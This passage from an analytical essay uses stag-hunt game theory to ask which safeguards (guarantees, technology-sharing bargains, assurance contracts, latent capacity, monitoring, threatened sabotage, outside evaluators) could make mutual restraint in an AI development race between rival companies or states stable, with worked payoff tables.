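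Without predators, a higher β would favour cooperation under both rules, because it would raise the joint payoff while the safe action's payoff stayed at c. Belief-based learners fail to cooperate when the rewards for exploiting others grow faster than the rewards for cooperating. Similarly, restraint does not become risk dominant when s and k are too large.

AI developers can't count on cultural learning, which requires a population in which some players already cooperate successfully and others can see how well they do. Two governments have nobody else to copy, and their advisers are likely to work out the best response to what the rival is doing. Golman and Page also attribute such clear-cut opposite results to how they set up the model, although they think the underlying mechanism is general.

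They also found that if the safe action pays more than three times what a lone cooperator gets, both kinds of learner almost always end up with the safe action as the number of possible cooperative actions grows. This is because having more ways to cooperate makes it harder for enough players to settle on the same one. If AI vastly expands the range of possible agreements, rivals may find it harder to agree on one.

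### What abundance could pay for

Drexler does not claim that wealth alone would be enough. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his essays, says, "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." His best answer to the fear of losing is that abundance could also provide protection. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he argues that AI would let states quickly design and build defensive systems on a huge scale and develop ways to verify that others were not preparing to attack. A rival's greater wealth would then be less of a threat.

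This would raise S, the loser's payoff. With Drexler's payoffs and a 10 per cent risk of war, joint restraint becomes risk dominant once S rises from −100 to above about 67. If good defences also reduced the winner's payoff from 100 to 95, S would only need to exceed about 52. Either way, the loser would have to be fairly prosperous and secure, not merely survive.

Timing is a serious difficulty because states would need this protection during the race. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler expects provably secure software to arrive first, followed by better verification and then enormous productive capacity. Mass deployment of defensive systems comes last because it depends on all the others. A government choosing between restraint and racing before then would have to rely on protection that nobody could yet build.

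*AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* therefore recommends that states plan for a switch to cooperation "late in the game, but before a crisis", rather than asking them to stop competing now. A state that held back alone before the switch would get only the share of the future abundance that its rival later chose to give it, unless the two had already arranged a guarantee that the rival could not withdraw.

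## Which safeguards make lone restraint less costly, and are they enough?

Greater abundance may not raise S, the payoff from restraining alone, so other safeguards have to. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, listed three changes that make cooperation in a stag hunt more likely: higher payoffs from cooperating (R or S), lower payoffs from defecting (T or P), and greater confidence on each side that the other will cooperate. He thought fear of being exploited, which corresponds to a low S, was the main driver of the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make others less safe.

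A hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Most states are less vulnerable than that. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, protected by the sea, could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. Jervis concluded that a state that can survive being cheated no longer has to choose at the same moment as its rival, and can hold back until it sees what the rival does, then respond.

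Jervis thought it best for a state to lose little if its rival cheats but a great deal if cooperation breaks down altogether. Protection that is worth as much during joint racing as during lone restraint raises the payoff from joint racing (P) along with the payoff from lone restraint (S), so the lone-restraint loss stays the same. Jervis also warned that a state that is safe because it is stronger than others can use its safety to exploit them.

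In the running example (R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0), the lone-restraint loss exceeds the gain from matching restraint by 2, so joint restraint becomes risk dominant once the rise in S and the fall in T add up to more than 2. Lowering T by one point reduces the belief threshold (q*) from 67 to 57 per cent. Raising S by one point instead reduces it to 60 per cent.

### Guarantees

The simplest way to raise S is to promise a payment to any player that restrains while its rival races.

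| Payment to a lone restrainer | Lone-restraint loss | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |

A guaranteed payment of more than 2 to a player that restrains alone makes joint restraint risk dominant. Above 4, restraint is better whatever the rival does, and joint racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the guarantee works, both players restrain and the sponsor pays nothing. A subsidy for every player that restrains would only have to exceed 1 to make joint restraint risk dominant, because it would raise R as well as S. But the sponsor would have to pay both players for as long as they restrained.

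Jervis gave the example of a "safety net" proposed in Rhodesia in the 1970s, which would guarantee white residents a fair price for their property if they left the country. He expected it to persuade more of them to stay, even though it made leaving easier. He assumed that each was willing to stay if most others did, but feared being among the last to go, when property would sell for least. The guaranteed price would let them wait without risking that loss.

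Avramopoulos (2016), in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, proposed an insurer from outside the game. His case was internet security, where an organisation that is alone in adopting a safer routing system pays for it but gains no protection. For AI companies, the obvious insurer is a government, but the sums are large. Suppose a company is worth $965 billion, the value investors put on Anthropic in 2026. If it would lose 40 per cent of that value by restraining alone and gain 10 per cent by matching a rival's restraint, the guarantee would have to exceed about $290 billion to make restraint risk-dominant. A government that wants its companies to win the race has little reason to offer such a guarantee.

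States have no richer outsider to insure them. Jervis also pointed out that a state that is exploited could, at worst, lose its sovereignty, and a defeated state might be unable to collect a debt.

Rivals could instead insure each other by each leaving a deposit with a third party. If one player raced alone, the third party would give that player's deposit to the other. If both raced, it would return both deposits. A deposit raises S and lowers T by the same amount, so in the running example it needs to exceed only 1. The third party would have to be outside both players' control and able to tell who had raced.

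Any such insurance creates moral hazard, meaning insured players have less reason to avoid the loss. A company already falling behind could stop developing and blame its losses on its rival. It would also have less reason to check on its rival. If the payment were above 10, a restrained player would prefer its rival to race, and might provoke it or falsely accuse it of racing. A payment between 2 and 4 avoids the worst of this because the restrained player still bears part of the loss.

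### Technology in return for restraint

A leading state could also share technology with its rival in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states racing towards a transformative form of AI. Research brings useful discoveries along the way, but also accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, the laggard gives up research, and the leader shares an older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the bargain, both return to the race.

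Cash often works less well than sharing technology. A laggard paid in one lump sum can take the money and carry on racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it pulls further ahead while the laggard holds back, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to pay. The laggard foresees this and would resume racing before that point. The leader foresees that and would stop paying even earlier, so the deal unravels. A laggard that keeps receiving technology stays close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word.

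Whether the bargain holds can depend on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides keep it when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and at three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad, the leader won't share at any gap, because it has less to fear from a race.

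Monitoring does not have to be perfect. A laggard that could do research in secret may still choose not to, because research costs money, an accident could expose the secret work, and the laggard gets the leader's older discoveries for free.

Stafford and Trager cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Under it, most countries agreed to go without nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Protection by nuclear-armed allies also contributed to this restraint. Some scholars deny that the treaty was meant to trade restraint for technology. There is also evidence that countries that received civilian nuclear help became more likely to pursue weapons, although joining the treaty made them less likely to start a weapons programme.

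The bargain is seriously limited as a way of slowing an AI race because only the laggard holds back. It makes restraint more rewarding for the laggard and reduces accidents, but the leader continues until it reaches transformative AI. The shared technology could also help a laggard that later decided to race, which would raise its T.

### Contracts that need enough signatures

In an assurance contract, people agree to contribute to a project only if enough others do. They get their money back if the project falls short of its goal (Marginal Revolution, *Assurance Contracts*, 2005). The economist Alex Tabarrok added a bonus for them in that case. His paper *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998) showed that offering to contribute then becomes a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do.

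Two AI developers could sign a similar contract to restrain. It would bind them only if both signed, and otherwise both would race, with a bonus for a player that had signed alone. In the running example, a player's payoffs would be:

| | Rival signs | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player signs** | 10 | 4 + bonus |
| **Player refuses** | 4 | 4 |

Signing is the better choice in both columns, and neither player ever restrains alone. This would be true even if T were 12, as in the prisoner's dilemma, because neither player could race while the contract bound only the other.

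But the table assumes that someone can enforce the contract. If nobody can, the signatories face the original game as soon as they sign. Avramopoulos makes the same assumption in his second proposal, an election in which players make voluntary commitments that an institution then enforces.

Laboratory tests of the bonus are encouraging. Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that it worked in his experiments with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. According to an abstract in *Alex Tabarrok's Forthcoming or Published Papers*, bonuses designed to encourage early contributions nearly doubled the success rate of fundraising campaigns, at very low cost. In theory the sponsor never pays a bonus, but Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* reports that in practice the bonus is paid about 33 per cent of the time, so a sponsor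 should expect some contracts to fail.

A LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that such contracts usually cannot raise much money, because it is hard to identify enough people who value the project above some minimum. An AI agreement needs far fewer signatures, but nearly every company may have to sign. A company that thinks the danger is small may prefer joint racing to joint restraint and refuse. Rivals with no wish to slow down could then sign just to collect the bonus.

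### Staying ready to restart

A player can also protect itself by keeping chips, staff and designs ready to restart development. Jervis noted that states with a margin of safety need not match every rival's arms in peacetime, since they can mobilise shortly before a war or even after it has begun. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that the US had such a margin, but supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union built the bomb first.

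This kind of *latent capacity* raises S because a player that restrains alone can soon rejoin the race. But a rival that has also stayed ready can start racing faster and get further ahead, which raises T. Joint restraint becomes risk dominant only if the rise in S exceeds the rise in T by more than 2 points.

| Rise in S | Rise in T | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 40% |
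| 3 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 75% |

In the last row, readiness makes restraint harder. If T rises by more than 2, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. T rises less when the restrained player can catch up quickly, because the racer's lead doesn't last. Readiness therefore helps most when it lets players respond quickly but gives them little advantage from starting first.

It also lets players punish a rival that breaks an agreement. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a strategy in which both companies keep to a safe pace until one departs from it, and then both race forever. This sustains permanent restraint if each company always prefers joint restraint to joint racing and the danger is low enough for the threat to be credible. A company that had dismantled its research could not make this threat. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh treat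 stopping as permanent, but they remark that if companies could restart, threats to do so might support an earlier stop or might prolong the race.

The nuclear precedent is somewhat reassuring, because most countries able to build nuclear weapons have chosen not to. But Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In AI, being ready to race may be harder to distinguish from racing, because developers can use the same chips to serve customers or train the next model.

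Chip export controls work by reducing a rival's readiness. US controls lower China's payoff from racing while the US holds back (T), but they also lower its payoff from holding back while the US races (S), because China would find it harder to catch up if the US broke an agreement.

### Catching a lone racer

Suppose monitoring catches a lone racer in time with probability d, so that its rival can respond and both receive P. The racer's expected payoff falls to 8 − 4d, and the restrained player's rises to 4d. The belief threshold is then

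q* = (4 − 4d)/6.

| Chance of catching a lone racer in time | T | S | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 0 | 67% |
| 25% | 7 | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 75% | 5 | 3 | 17% |

Joint restraint becomes risk dominant once d exceeds 25 per cent. Monitoring can achieve this even when its odds of success are fairly low, because it both lowers T and raises S. It can even turn the prisoner's dilemma with T = 12 into a stag hunt when d exceeds 25 per cent, and joint restraint becomes risk dominant in that game when d exceeds 50 per cent.

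Monitoring also adds to the effect of a guarantee. Neither a 15 per cent chance of detection nor a guarantee of 1 brings the threshold below 50 per cent by itself, but together they bring it just below that level if the guarantee pays out only when the racer escapes detection.

False alarms have the opposite effect. If monitors wrongly accuse a restrained player 20 per cent of the time, and both players then race, R falls from 10 to 8.8. The chance of catching a real racer would then have to exceed 40 per cent.

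A player that learns of a race too late may have lost already. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long the delay can be before joint restraint fails. A company's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, so a company that breaks the agreement can race for that long before its rival responds. By then the company that broke the agreement has a lead of L × (1 − g), where g is the safe pace as a fraction of top speed. At intermediate levels of danger, joint restraint is an equilibrium only if L is no longer than a maximum, L*, at which the head start is worth exactly as much as permanent restraint.

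The next table applies their formula to companies whose profits rise at a rate of 2 with their own progress and fall at a rate of 1 with their rival's. The safe pace is half the top speed, the discount rate is 3, and the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research.

| Disaster rate while AI is ahead of safety research | Longest lag that allows joint restraint | If one period is a year |
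|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 periods | 1 month |
| 0.7 | 0.20 periods | 2 months |
| 0.8 | 0.35 periods | 4 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 periods | 7 months |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

Rivals need to detect a breach sooner when the technology is less dangerous, because a secret lead is worth more when whoever holds it is likely to survive. Earlier detection makes an agreement easier to keep, but it does not ensure that rivals reach one, because joint racing remains an equilibrium however quickly a breach is detected.

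### When faster news makes matters worse

More transparency can also do harm if stopping is permanent and trust is low. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that when companies cannot be sure a rival would ever stop, faster news that a company has stopped can leave racing as the only equilibrium.

Faster news that a company has stopped makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it makes stopping together at an agreed moment less attractive, because a company can break the agreement and keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped. The faster the news, the less time that company spends exposed to disaster while it waits.

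In their main numerical example, suppose each company thinks its rival is only about 8 per cent likely to be rational.

| Average delay before news of a stop | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 periods | Stopping together is an equilibrium, and so is racing until disaster |
| 0.56 to 2.3 periods | Both race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| Less than 0.56 periods | Stopping first is worthwhile, so racing forever with certainty is not an equilibrium |

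Cutting the monitoring delay from three periods to one would therefore remove the only chance of stopping. In this example, the problem arises only when trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent. If the companies trusted each other more, stopping first would become worthwhile before the delay was short enough to rule out stopping together. The problem also depends on companies being unable to restart, since a company that can restart risks less by stopping before it has confirmation.

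### Threatening sabotage

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* cites *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, for the idea that the US and China might sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. A state that expected sabotage would gain less by racing alone, so T would fall. The restrained state could also use sabotage to recover its position, which would raise S.

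Suppose a restrained state always detects and sabotages a lone racer. The sabotage returns both states to a payoff of 4 unless it starts a war, which happens with probability w and leaves both with −20. T and S are then both 4 − 24w. At a 10 per cent risk of war, each is 1.6 and the belief threshold falls from 67 to 22 per cent.

The threat works only if the racer believes it. The restrained state would get 0 without sabotage, so sabotage is the better choice only if the risk of war is below one in six. Above that, a racer that understands the payoffs can ignore the threat, and the threshold returns to 67 per cent. A state that regards defeat as almost as bad as war would accept a higher risk, which makes its threat more believable. But war would also be more likely if the threat failed.

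A second objection is that a government may mistake permitted work for a secret race. Jervis's comparison of Britain and Austria suggests that the most vulnerable states are the most likely to make this mistake, because waiting for clear evidence is too dangerous for them. A mistaken attack would end joint restraint even though both states had kept their word.

A racer could also use sabotage to destroy its rival's ability to restart, which would lower S and raise T. The ability to disable a rival's data centres therefore falls short of Jervis's ideal, which was protection that a state cannot use to threaten others. A racer could also spread its computing across hidden or well-defended sites, making sabotage less likely to succeed. Companies cannot lawfully threaten sabotage, so this safeguard is not available in a race between companies in the same country.

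### The safeguards of late 2026

Embedded evaluators come closest to changing the payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could track a company's internal progress and so shorten or eliminate the detection lag. If rivals learned of a breach early enough to respond, T would fall and S would rise. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, but they have not accepted a limit on how fast they develop AI. Until the companies agree on a pace and on who learns of a breach, evaluators change neither payoff. Evaluators at US companies also provide no information about Chinese rivals.

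The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It doesn't penalise a company that races alone or compensate one that restrains alone. If it makes AI development safer at every company, it could make restraint harder. Suppose it adds 1 point to T, P and S, because a racing company is less of a danger to itself and others. The lone-restraint loss would still be 4, but the gain from matching restraint would fall from 2 to 1, and the belief threshold would rise from 67 to 80 per cent. Both players would be better off than before in every outcome except joint restraint, where their payoffs would not change.

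Axios reported that the US and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The channel could keep a false alarm from ending an agreement, or an accident from leading to war. It could also make each government more confident of the other's intentions, which would raise q without changing q*. But it does not lower T, because neither side can use it to check how fast the other is developing AI. It also does not raise S, because neither side has promised anything to a rival that restrains alone.
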